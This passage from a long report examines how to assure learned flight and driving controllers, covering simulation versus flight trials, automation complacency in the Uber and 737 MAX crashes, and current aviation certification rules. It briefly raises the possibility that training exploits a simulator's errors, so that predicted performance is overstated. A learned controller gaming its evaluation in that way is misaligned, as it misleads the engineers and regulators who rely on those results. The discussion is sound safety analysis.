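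The team excluded a few drone crashes as outliers. Some happened because the battery was low, and others because natural light disrupted the cameras that tracked the drones. The model included neither problem. Excluding these flights is reasonable for testing the theorem, because its assumptions had failed. But an operator has to count them, because crashes matter to customers whether or not the model covers the cause.

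Fifty flights without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 6%, at 95% confidence. Three additional crashes would raise that limit to about 14% for all 53 flights. To keep the guarantee useful in service, the operator would need to check the battery before each flight and give the drone a safe response to lost tracking. More simulated runs would not have revealed the need for either precaution, because the simulator left out batteries and sunlight.

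### Virtual tests in aircraft approval

Aircraft manufacturers already want to use simulation as evidence for approval. Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* describes replacing some physical tests with virtual ones, which the German Aerospace Center (DLR) thinks could bring new technology into use faster. Engineers can also simulate engine failures and violent gusts that would endanger a crew in a real flight, and they can repeat the virtual tests after every design change.

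Flight tests can reveal effects that nobody put into the simulator. Levine (2026), in *NASA Uses Subscale Aircraft to Accelerate Flight Innovation*, writes that testing new ideas in flight remains one of NASA's most effective ways to reduce risk. NASA's small-scale aircraft fly in real air without risking a crew or a full-sized prototype. Engineers still need to compare the results with the full-sized aircraft, because air flows differently around a small wing.

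A virtual test deserves as much weight as the physical test it replaces only if engineers have checked the simulator against measurements from the same conditions. A simulator that matches measurements in level flight may still be inaccurate in a spin. Checking the simulator this way is hard for the learned controller that recovers a jet trainer from a stall, because the recoveries that most need simulation have the least flight data.

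Engineers should also allow for the simulator's known error when judging each result. Demir and colleagues treated forces below −2 g as potentially lethal. Under that limit, a simulated recovery that reaches −1.7 g should fail if the simulator was wrong by up to 0.4 g in comparison flights, because the real aircraft could reach −2.1 g.

The flights used to check the simulator have to be separate from those that engineers used to adjust it, and the learned controller itself should fly them. A simulator that correctly predicts the results of a human pilot's manoeuvres may be wrong about manoeuvres that a training algorithm found by searching that simulator. Aircraft manufacturers face a milder version of this problem when they optimise a wing by computer, and they still test the wing in a wind tunnel and in flight.

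### Predictions registered before real trials

People disagree about how far to trust simulation partly because they usually see simulated results compared with real flights only after engineers have adjusted the simulator and decided which flights to exclude. In a fairer test, the developer would deposit its predictions with an outside body before the first real flight, along with the exact versions of the controller and simulator and the rules for excluding flights. Someone other than the developer would then choose the test conditions within the operational design domain.

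The predictions should cover more than crashes. Before each flight, the developer could predict a range with a 90% chance of containing the delivery drone's closest distance to the building. In 100 flights, about 90 results should fall within their ranges. If only 75 did, the simulator would almost certainly be wrong, since a correct one would do that badly in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 100 flights. A hundred flights would therefore be enough to expose a poor simulator, even if the drone never crashed.

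Such trials could also test whether training exploits a simulator's errors. Engineers would fly two controllers on the same drone, one trained in the simulator and one designed by hand, and compare how well the simulator predicted each one's performance. If the predictions were equally accurate for both across many machines, regulators would have good reason to give simulated evidence more weight. If the simulator consistently overestimated the trained controller's performance, regulators should give little weight to a guarantee that comes from the same simulator used for training.

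## Whether people and organisations rely too much on automation declared safe

Trials like these protect the public only if somebody keeps comparing predictions with results after a machine enters service. Critics of safety guarantees expect people to do this less over time. They argue that once someone has declared a machine safe, operators stop watching it, engineers stop testing it, and managers and regulators stop asking about it.

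No published experiment appears to have measured how closely people watch a controller they believe is mathematically guaranteed. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways to justify trust in autonomous machines, covers formal proofs and lists experiments on their effects as future work. The critics' claim therefore rests on evidence from other automation, none of which had a reach-avoid guarantee.

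### Operators who stop watching

People who oversee a machine that almost always works tend to check it less and less, which psychologists call automation complacency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that researchers have found it in air traffic control and simulated industrial plants, and that people are worse at noticing failures when a machine rarely fails. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and is hard to reduce through training. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a trade-off in which more automation improves routine work but makes people worse at noticing failures and reacting to them.

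A proof could therefore increase complacency even if everyone understood it perfectly, just by making failures rarer. That doesn't necessarily make the machine more dangerous. Let $f$ be the number of failures per million miles that need a human rescue, and $m$ the share of them that the operator misses. The crash rate is $fm$, so a new controller is safer if

$$f_{\text{new}}\,m_{\text{new}} \;<\; f_{\text{old}}\,m_{\text{old}}.$$

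Suppose a car needs its operator to intervene 100 times per million miles, and the operator misses 10% of those failures, which causes 10 crashes. With a controller proved safe, the operator needs to intervene only 5 times but has grown complacent and misses half of the failures. That causes 2.5 crashes, so the car is still safer. If the proved controller needed 50 interventions, there would be 25 crashes and the public would be worse off.

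At worst, a complacent operator misses every failure, which multiplies the crash rate by $1/m_{\text{old}}$, or ten in this example. A proof that cuts failures more than tenfold therefore makes the car safer even if the operator no longer catches any. Complacency can do the most harm where the operator used to catch nearly every failure. If the operator had been catching 99% of failures, the proof would have to cut them more than a hundredfold to give the same assurance.

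### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was still developing the car's driving software and paid an operator to sit in the driver's seat and take over when the software failed.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it ignored her previous positions each time the classification changed. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

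The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. According to the NTSB, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Nobody had told the operator that the car was safe. She had completed three weeks of training, and the investigators ruled out a lack of knowledge of the system as a factor. But she had also completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her case suggests that uneventful experience can make people complacent even without a guarantee of safety. It also suggests that listing a proof's assumptions won't keep an operator alert, since she already knew that the software could fail.

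The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green objects to this order of blame. He argues that repeating the route so many times made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that the term "automation complacency" wrongly places the fault in the operator's mind. He has a good point about the design of the job, and the NTSB itself wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Still, the operator chose to watch a television show, and Uber could have discovered such behaviour by reviewing its own videos. After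 the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds.

### What a "mathematically proven" label changes

The experiment closest to the critics' claim is about financial advice. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest any part of it. One group got a software adviser and were told nothing about quality checks. A second group read that TÜV, a German company known for inspecting cars, had checked the software's working processes, and a third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the software worked correctly. A fourth group got a human adviser.

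| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Felt understanding (1–5) | Mean sum invested | Median sum invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, no information | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Software, TÜV label | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Software, proof label | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The labels had no significant effect on trust or on the sum invested. Tausch and colleagues nevertheless point to the higher median in the proof group and suggest that the label may influence behaviour without people realising it. This is possible, but the evidence is weak because the answers varied so much that the proof label's true effect on the mean sum could plausibly range from a fall of €3,000 to a rise of €12,000. The result for trust is more precise and makes a rise of more than about a tenth of a point unlikely. An earlier study they cite also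 found that a seal promising a mathematical proof did not increase trust.

The proof label did make people feel they understood the software better, although the researchers had explained little about what such a proof involves. This could affect safety, because people who wrongly think they know a machine's limits may see less reason to check them. There is some precedent in online shopping. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor in which shoppers took a seal about a website's business and security practices as a sign that its products were good.

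Once participants learned how their investment had turned out, they rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, although the researchers had told them that market conditions were partly responsible. The outcome therefore influenced their ratings far more than any label did, which is consistent with the Uber case.

Participants in this experiment had no real money at stake and did not have to monitor anything. Deciding how much imaginary money to hand over is very different from deciding whether to look up from a phone. The study is mild evidence against the idea that the word "proven" makes the public trust a machine, and it provides little evidence about professional operators.

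### The Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers and regulators made most of the important decisions in the Boeing 737 MAX case. Engineers wrote the software involved by hand, so it was not a learned controller, and it had no reach-avoid guarantee.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push its nose up further when the wings already met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains that pilots could reverse the movement with switches, but that MCAS would act again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

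On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the wing flaps for the last time, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but not fully at the end, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right, killing 157 people.

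In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and immediately correct it, so it classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Boeing checked this assumption in a simulator, but simulated only the stabiliser's movement. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how so many warnings at once would affect the pilots.

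Boeing also had evidence that some pilots might react too slowly. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure report in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The first MCAS movement on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds. If the stabiliser moved at a steady rate, a pilot who reacted after four seconds would have had to reverse 40% of that movement, and one who took ten seconds, all of it. Boeing did not tell its customers or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this test, and the rules did not require it to.

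The FAA delegates some of its approval work to Boeing employees, who check whether designs comply with its rules. In 2016 one of them raised concerns within Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not report them to the FAA. An international panel of regulators later found that the FAA lacked the knowledge of MCAS and the involvement it needed to assess Boeing's work properly. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees doing the delegated work.

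AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes in the aircraft's approval. The audit also found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House staff concluded that the regulatory system itself was flawed, because an aircraft could comply with the rules and still crash twice within five months.

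After the first crash, the FAA again relied on pilots, ordering new instructions that told them to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew apparently did switch it off, but the aircraft was still pushing nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that they later switched the motor back on, and MCAS acted again. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash, later than China, the European Union and Canada. Its review of the aircraft's return to service (FAA, 2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion in criminal penalties and compensation, according to DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021).

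The case supports only part of the critics' claim. Most MAX pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, so they can't have relied on it too much. Boeing's engineers relied too much on the pilots, not on the automation. The FAA did rely too much on Boeing, but PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that Boeing had withheld key information from it, so this reliance doesn't necessarily mean that the FAA had stopped asking questions. The House staff also blame commercial pressure to compete with Airbus, which would have existed whether or not anyone had declared MCAS safe.

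### What carries over to learned controllers

Dalrymple and colleagues defend proofs partly on the grounds that a model's assumptions are explicit. But Boeing's assumptions about pilots were also explicit. They were in its safety assessment and matched FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft models. Writing an assumption down doesn't help much if everyone treats it as settled. This applies to any guarantee for a learned controller that includes a human response, such as "the operator takes over within four seconds".

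The danger of relying on one sensor also applies to controllers that have been proved safe. A proof that MCAS always lowers the nose when the measured angle is too steep could have been correct on both flights. An analysis of the closed loop that allowed for one sensor being wrong by 20 degrees and the pilot taking ten seconds to respond would probably have failed to prove safety, which would have been a useful warning. Formal methods could therefore have helped Boeing if somebody had chosen to include those conditions.

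Other features of the MCAS case apply less well to neural networks. MCAS followed a rule that an engineer could explain to a pilot in two sentences, which is impossible for most neural networks. On the other hand, Boeing presented MCAS as an extension of an existing system and didn't classify it as safety-critical, so the FAA scrutinised it less. A neural network flying an airliner would be too unusual to avoid scrutiny in that way, at least until regulators had approved many such systems.

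Engineers might also deliberately test a proved controller less, which supporters of proofs count as a benefit. Reducing tests that look for errors in the controller itself is reasonable. It becomes dangerous if engineers also drop tests of the proof's assumptions, such as how quickly operators respond or how often sensors fail. There is no direct evidence on which tests engineers would drop.

### When people trust automation too little

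Too little trust in automation can also cause harm, and it contributed to the Uber crash. When Uber's software detected an imminent collision, it delayed hard braking for one second in case the alarm was false. After that second, it still didn't brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if hard braking could prevent the crash completely.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which was disabled while Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test with a dummy also showed that the system could avoid the collision or greatly reduce the speed. Uber later changed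 its radar frequency so that both systems could run together.

People can also be safer when they rely heavily on automation. Automatic ground collision avoidance has saved fighter pilots who were unconscious. Waymo's passengers don't monitor the driving, yet its taxis have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. When there is no operator to become complacent, safety depends more on whether engineers and managers keep checking the system.

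Distrust is sometimes right, though. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. The captain switched off the electric trim, found that the problem returned when he switched it back on, and switched it off again. The crew flew on by hand and landed safely. Operators therefore need a way to tell when automation is no longer trustworthy, which a general instruction to trust it more or less does not provide.

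### An experiment on guarantees

Researchers could test the critics' claim by having operators oversee a simulated car. All the operators would oversee the same learned controller, but they would be randomly split into four groups that read different descriptions of it. One group would read nothing about its safety, another would read its test record, a third would read that it had a mathematical guarantee, and a fourth would read about the guarantee and its assumptions, such as that the cameras detect every pedestrian. Eventually one of those assumptions would fail, and the researchers would record where each operator was looking and whether they took over in time.

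Suppose 80% of operators take over in time without a guarantee and the researchers want to detect a fall to 65%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs

$$n \;\approx\; \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80\times0.20+0.65\times0.35)}{(0.80-0.65)^2} \;\approx\; 135$$

people, or 540 in total, about as many as Tausch and colleagues recruited. The time required is a bigger obstacle. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, 80 people judged whether images were mostly orange or blue with help from an automated assistant, and learned the right answer after every image. An operator of a very safe car might wait months to see one failure. The experiment would need many uneventful sessions before the failure, and each operator could provide only one clean result, because most would watch more closely afterwards.

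The researchers should also vary how often the car needs help before the final failure. If this affected the operators' behaviour but the description did not, critics would have little reason to worry about the word "guaranteed", though they would still have reason to worry about asking people to monitor very reliable machines. If operators who read the assumptions did better than those who read only about the guarantee, developers could easily reduce the risk by telling operators the assumptions.

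A similar trial could test engineers and regulators. Each would review a delivery drone's safety case containing one false assumption, such as an unrealistic reaction time for a remote pilot. Half of the safety cases would also include a correct proof based on that assumption. If reviewers who saw the proof found the error less often or asked for fewer tests, that would be direct evidence that people question a system less when it comes with a guarantee.

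## What aviation regulators accept as evidence

Aviation regulators already let companies replace some software tests with mathematical proofs. But the rules for using these proofs suit hand-written programs, and neither the European nor the US regulator has finished equivalent rules for learned controllers.

### How regulators approve aircraft software now

Engineers first work out how much harm a failure could do. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* lists five severity classes, each with a matching design assurance level. That level determines how much work developers must do under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software that both the FAA and EASA accept.

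| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Usual limit per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision by itself |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | No set amount |
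| No safety effect | E | None | 0 | No set amount |

The failure-rate limits for airliners apply to whole systems. DO-178C sets no failure rate for software, because a programming mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, whereas worn parts fail at random. Instead, the standard requires more checks at higher levels, which reflect how severe a failure would be, so underestimating the severity leads to too few checks. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which corresponds to level C.

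The checks follow a chain from requirement to code. Suppose an autopilot must never bank an aircraft by more than 30 degrees. A programmer turns this into a more detailed requirement (if the commanded angle exceeds 30 degrees, use 30) and then into a line of code. A tester commands 40 degrees and checks that the output is 30. A reviewer can trace any line of code back to its requirement. If no test runs a line that raises the limit to 45 degrees, the developers have to find out whether they forgot a test, forgot a requirement, or left in code that shouldn't be there.

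DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets a company use formal methods to replace some tests with a proof that the code meets a requirement for every input. The notation must have an exact meaning, the method must be sound, and the company must justify every assumption. The company must also show that its requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. It must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about code can't detect a faulty processor. Airbus has used proofs in place of some tests of small pieces of software for the A380.

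### Where a trained network breaks the chain

A programmer can show that code reproduces a network's weights, but, as the FAA explains, nobody can trace the weights themselves to a higher-level requirement. For example, a network shaped like the docking controller of Mandal and colleagues has about 560 weights, and none of them corresponds to the speed limit. Engineers also normally list the ways each part can fail and what would follow, but with a network they may be unable to identify the abnormal behaviour in advance.

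Measures of how much code the tests exercise also stop being useful for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input uses all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage, even if the network gives a dangerous command for the next input.

The FAA's existing regulations require equipment to do its intended job without creating an unacceptable hazard. The FAA expects these regulations to be adequate for neural networks that stay fixed after training, but it considers the guidance on how to comply, including the software standard, inadequate for them. A company with a learned controller therefore has to agree with the FAA on a new way to show that the controller complies.

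Engineers can repair the chain by giving the network an exact specification. Christensen and colleagues describe this approach for collision avoidance networks with stored corrections. The original advice table serves as the specification, so a system that matches every entry has passed a test of every requirement. A reach-avoid requirement limits where the machine may go but doesn't prescribe the right command in each state. Engineers therefore can't check each command against the requirement and need evidence about the closed loop instead.

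### The European proposal

On 10 November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by publishing a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA (2026) classifies AI by the role of the human user. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person who decides, and at Level 2, it acts automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time, as a delivery drone might.

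The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. It applies to supervised learning, in which developers supply the right answer for each training example, and to unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns without those answers. EASA will extend it to reinforcement learning later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

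Companies have to provide evidence on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA developed the assurance steps in earlier concept papers, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise. In simplified form, a developer has to:

1. Define what the network must do and its operational design domain.
2. Collect data for training and testing, and show that they are accurate, complete and representative.
3. Train the network and record how each version came about.
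4. Measure its performance on independent data, and calculate how much worse it could do on new inputs.
5. Transfer the fixed network to the flight computer and show that its behaviour has not deteriorated.
6. Verify the whole system.

The fourth step is simplest for a network that answers one question at a time. If it makes mistakes on a share $\hat{e}$ of $n$ independent test examples, a standard result gives, with confidence $1-\delta$,

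$$e \;\le\; \hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $e$ is its true error rate in the same conditions. A network that misreads 1% of 10,000 runway signs therefore has a true error rate of at most about 2.2%, at 95% confidence.

This calculation doesn't work for the individual commands of a learned controller. Successive states in a flight aren't independent, because each command helps determine the next state. There is also no list of correct commands. After retraining, the controller may fly different paths, so states that represented the old version's flights may not represent the new one's. Developers can treat each whole flight as one example instead, but they then need thousands of flights rather than thousands of recorded states.

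### What EASA has added since

EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation, but it had not appeared by September. Comments on the first proposal closed in March, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA still had to respond to them. EASA's paper from that month lists the first proposal among its recent work but not a second.

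EASA's concept papers go further. Proposed Issue 03, released for comment in June 2026 (EASA, 2026), adds reinforcement learning, AI that reasons from explicit knowledge, and Level 3 systems whose human user may be remote or absent. This brings learned controllers for autonomous flight into EASA's guidance, which is not binding. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters, quotes EASA's warning that the proposal is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". According to the summary, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of such a system and aims to limit and manage the uncertainty.

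The same summary describes a proposal to take account of the lives a system saves. If an AI system makes flying safer overall, its developer could apply for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. This exception could exclude some of the most useful systems. A network that recovers a jet trainer from a stall might save many pilots, but a wrong command from it could destroy the aircraft.

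### Research on proofs and generalisation

In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace reported on ForMuLA, a project in which engineers applied formal verification tools to a neural network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. They checked properties such as stability, meaning that a small change in a sensor reading changes the estimate only slightly. This is useful evidence of robustness, but the project didn't cover closed-loop control because the network doesn't steer anything.

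A second project, MLEAP, dealt with the data and generalisation steps. EASA (2024) reports that the project examined whether data are representative, what guarantees developers can give about a model's performance on new inputs, and how robust models and training methods are. EASA used early findings in its 2024 concept paper and is using the final report in its rulemaking. These topics concern a network and its training more than an aircraft's path over time, so a company with a reach-avoid proof would still have to explain to EASA where its evidence fits.

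### The joint standard

US and European regulators accept DO-178C partly because an international committee wrote it. A similar committee is preparing a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning, only networks that don't change in service, and only functions up to level C. Reinforcement learning is among the techniques planned for the second issue.

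The first ballot on the standard's first issue drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish the issue in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish, by 30 June 2027, an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. The committee began work in 2019, and at this pace a finished standard for learned controllers seems unlikely before the end of the decade.

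### The US position

The FAA prefers to agree on evidence with one applicant at a time and write general rules later. It records each agreement in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such agreement with Collins Aerospace, whose small neural network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of its data and training, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how such evidence could show compliance.

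The FAA also objects that the joint standard concentrates too much on how developers work and too little on the network that flies. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of that network, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and its behaviour outside the operational design domain. This should favour formal proofs, because a proof is evidence about the finished controller and remains valid even if the training process was messy.

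Learned controllers may be easiest to certify on small drones. The FAA's roadmap says level D may be appropriate for a small uncrewed aircraft even when a failure could lead to loss of control. On an airliner, the same failure could require level A. If the FAA applied the software standard, a delivery drone's developers could therefore face 26 objectives instead of 71, though they would still need a way to meet the objectives that don't suit neural networks.

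### The docking controller as an applicant

If a company applied for approval of the docking controller as if it were part of an aircraft, the proof about docking within the speed limit would help with some of the regulators' objectives but not others.

| Objective | What the proof contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Precise requirements | Formulas for the speed limit and the docking area | Other hazards, such as running out of fuel |
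| Correct behaviour in the declared conditions | Every permitted starting state | Starts from further away |
| Generalisation to new inputs | No unchecked states within the proved region | Differences between model and machine |
| Robustness | Little, because the model has no random disturbances | Sensor noise and unexpected forces |
| Same behaviour on the flight computer | Nothing | Rounding and processor faults |
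| Safety after a failure | Nothing | A stuck thruster or lost sensor |
| Human factors | A speed limit that operators can read | How they notice a problem and take over |
| Monitoring in service | Assumptions that software can check | Who responds when one fails |

The proof is most useful for covering the states between those tested, where tests are weakest. Even then, DO-333 would not fully cover the docking proof, because the standard concerns whether software meets its requirements and the proof also includes a model of how the craft moves. The company would have to justify that model as part of the safety assessment of the whole system.

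A provably safe controller could probably avoid a detailed review of its training software. EASA's position is that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. By the same reasoning, the program that trains the controller needs less scrutiny because a verifier checks the result. The verifier itself would need close scrutiny, particularly for rounding errors, since Szász and colleagues fooled every verifier they tested.

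*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) offers a framework for organising such evidence. It adapts an existing method for building assurance arguments about machine learning, and its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. A company could use a reach-avoid proof to support one claim in such an argument and add tests of the sensors, the flight computer and the backup.

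In Europe, though, EASA would reject the application without examining the proof. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will initially accept only supervised learning completed before flight, and no learned components at levels A or B. If breaking the speed limit could destroy the craft, the controller would be level A. The FAA has no equivalent ban on reinforcement learning, but it wants to start with much less critical functions.

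Excluding a finished controller because of how it was trained is hard to defend. The company could use its controller to label a million states with commands, then train a second network to copy them. The second network would be trained by supervised learning, but it would be no safer than the original. The restriction makes more sense as a judgement about evidence, because supervised learning usually starts from answers that somebody has checked independently. A sound closed-loop proof could independently check a controller trained by reinforcement learning, so EASA would have a good reason to admit proved controllers before unproved ones, starting at low levels.

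Probabilistic guarantees face a further obstacle at level A. To support a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours on its own, the certificate of Žikelić and colleagues would need a score that rises a billionfold before harm occurs on a one-hour flight. The required rise was far smaller in every guarantee they verified.

### What companies are asking regulators to approve

Two prominent companies working on pilotless flight describe using conventional automation for critical functions, and neither description suggests that a learned controller flies the aircraft. Reliable Robotics wants to fly Cessna Caravan cargo aircraft with a remote pilot. In 2023 it announced that the FAA had accepted its certification plan, which relied on existing regulations and needed no special conditions or exemptions. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing an air taxi with no pilot on board.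 When it presented the aircraft in 2022, it said the decision-making software follows set procedures and produces deterministic outcomes.

Neural networks are entering aviation mainly as advisers. Besides Collins's altitude advice, the Swiss company Daedalean has sought approval for a camera system that uses networks to spot other aircraft for the pilot. Kairós Aeroespacial has a cockpit system that helps crews compare options, and the company writes in its product description that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". The system was one of ten finalists in an EASA competition in September 2026.

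Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first European approvals of machine learning by the end of 2025, but EASA mentions none in its September 2026 paper. Even if some systems have been approved, approval of a system that advises pilots would provide little evidence about a controller. A pilot can reject bad advice about cruising altitude, but a bad command to a control surface may take effect before anyone notices.

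### Why regulators want frozen networks

Both regulators are starting with networks that stop learning before they fly. The FAA calls these "learned" and distinguishes them from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. The main argument for freezing the weights is that tests and proofs apply to only one set of them. If the weights change during every flight, nobody has tested or verified the version in the air. After a crash, investigators would also have to recover the exact weights in use at the time.

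A frozen controller can't learn to compensate for a worn propeller or an unusually heavy parcel. Companies can partly make up for this by recording flight data, retraining the controller on the ground and submitting each new version for checking. The FAA sees a benefit in this because the data can quickly reveal faults in service, but the time needed to check each version limits how often a company can update its controller. Fast verification would help, and Kresse and colleagues could verify and repair a small controller in seconds, though a regulator would still want to see that the company's assumptions held for the new version.

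Another compromise, used by Feng and colleagues, is to freeze the network but let its runtime guard adapt. For a network that does learn in flight, the FAA says safety assurance would have to be part of the operating environment or the learning process. A runtime guard is one way to do this because it works whatever the network's weights are. Freezing is therefore a sensible rule for controllers whose safety depends on their weights, but controllers with a reliable guard need not stay frozen.

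### Faster and slower routes

Political pressure in the United States favours faster aircraft certification. *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, cited long approval times and international competition when he called for the change. A Senate bill from February 2026 would make the FAA turn recurring issue papers into stable policy where appropriate (Congress.wiki, *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act*, 2026). Later applicants would then not have to negotiate the same points again. The bill would also revise the rules for delegating approval work to industry. More delegation could weaken oversight, according to Congress.wiki's summary, and the 737 MAX gives some reason to take that warning seriously.

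Supporters of a faster route also question whether neural networks need special treatment. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an industry representative named Ford argues for judging each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety instead of reinventing assurance. This is reasonable for a system that advises on cruising altitude, since its worst behaviour is mild. It is less convincing for a flight controller, whose worst behaviour is hard to establish because the network's weights can't be traced to requirements. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, instead recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring.

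Automating certification paperwork could save time but can also hide weaknesses. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) propose a single score for level D systems, a weighted average of scores for development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management. A score from 90 to 100 counts as "optimal assurance". With equal weights, a system could score 60 for verification and 100 for the other three and still reach 90. A minimum score for each part would prevent good record-keeping from making up for poor testing.

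The case for a slower route is that regulators need experience before they can recognise bad evidence, and starting with advisers and small drones lets them get that experience where mistakes do less harm. But that experience alone can't show that a level A controller is safe, because no small fleet can fly the billions of hours needed. So the FAA and EASA will have to decide what else could justify moving to higher levels. They could begin by asking some developers of small drones to submit a closed-loop proof alongside their tests, then compare the failures in service with the assumptions in each proof.

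## What road and machinery rules require

Road and machinery regulators focus less than the FAA and EASA on how developers write software, and more on the finished machine and its manufacturer. None of the main regimes requires a mathematical proof that a learned controller is safe. Most would accept one as evidence but give it no special weight.

### The United Nations rules

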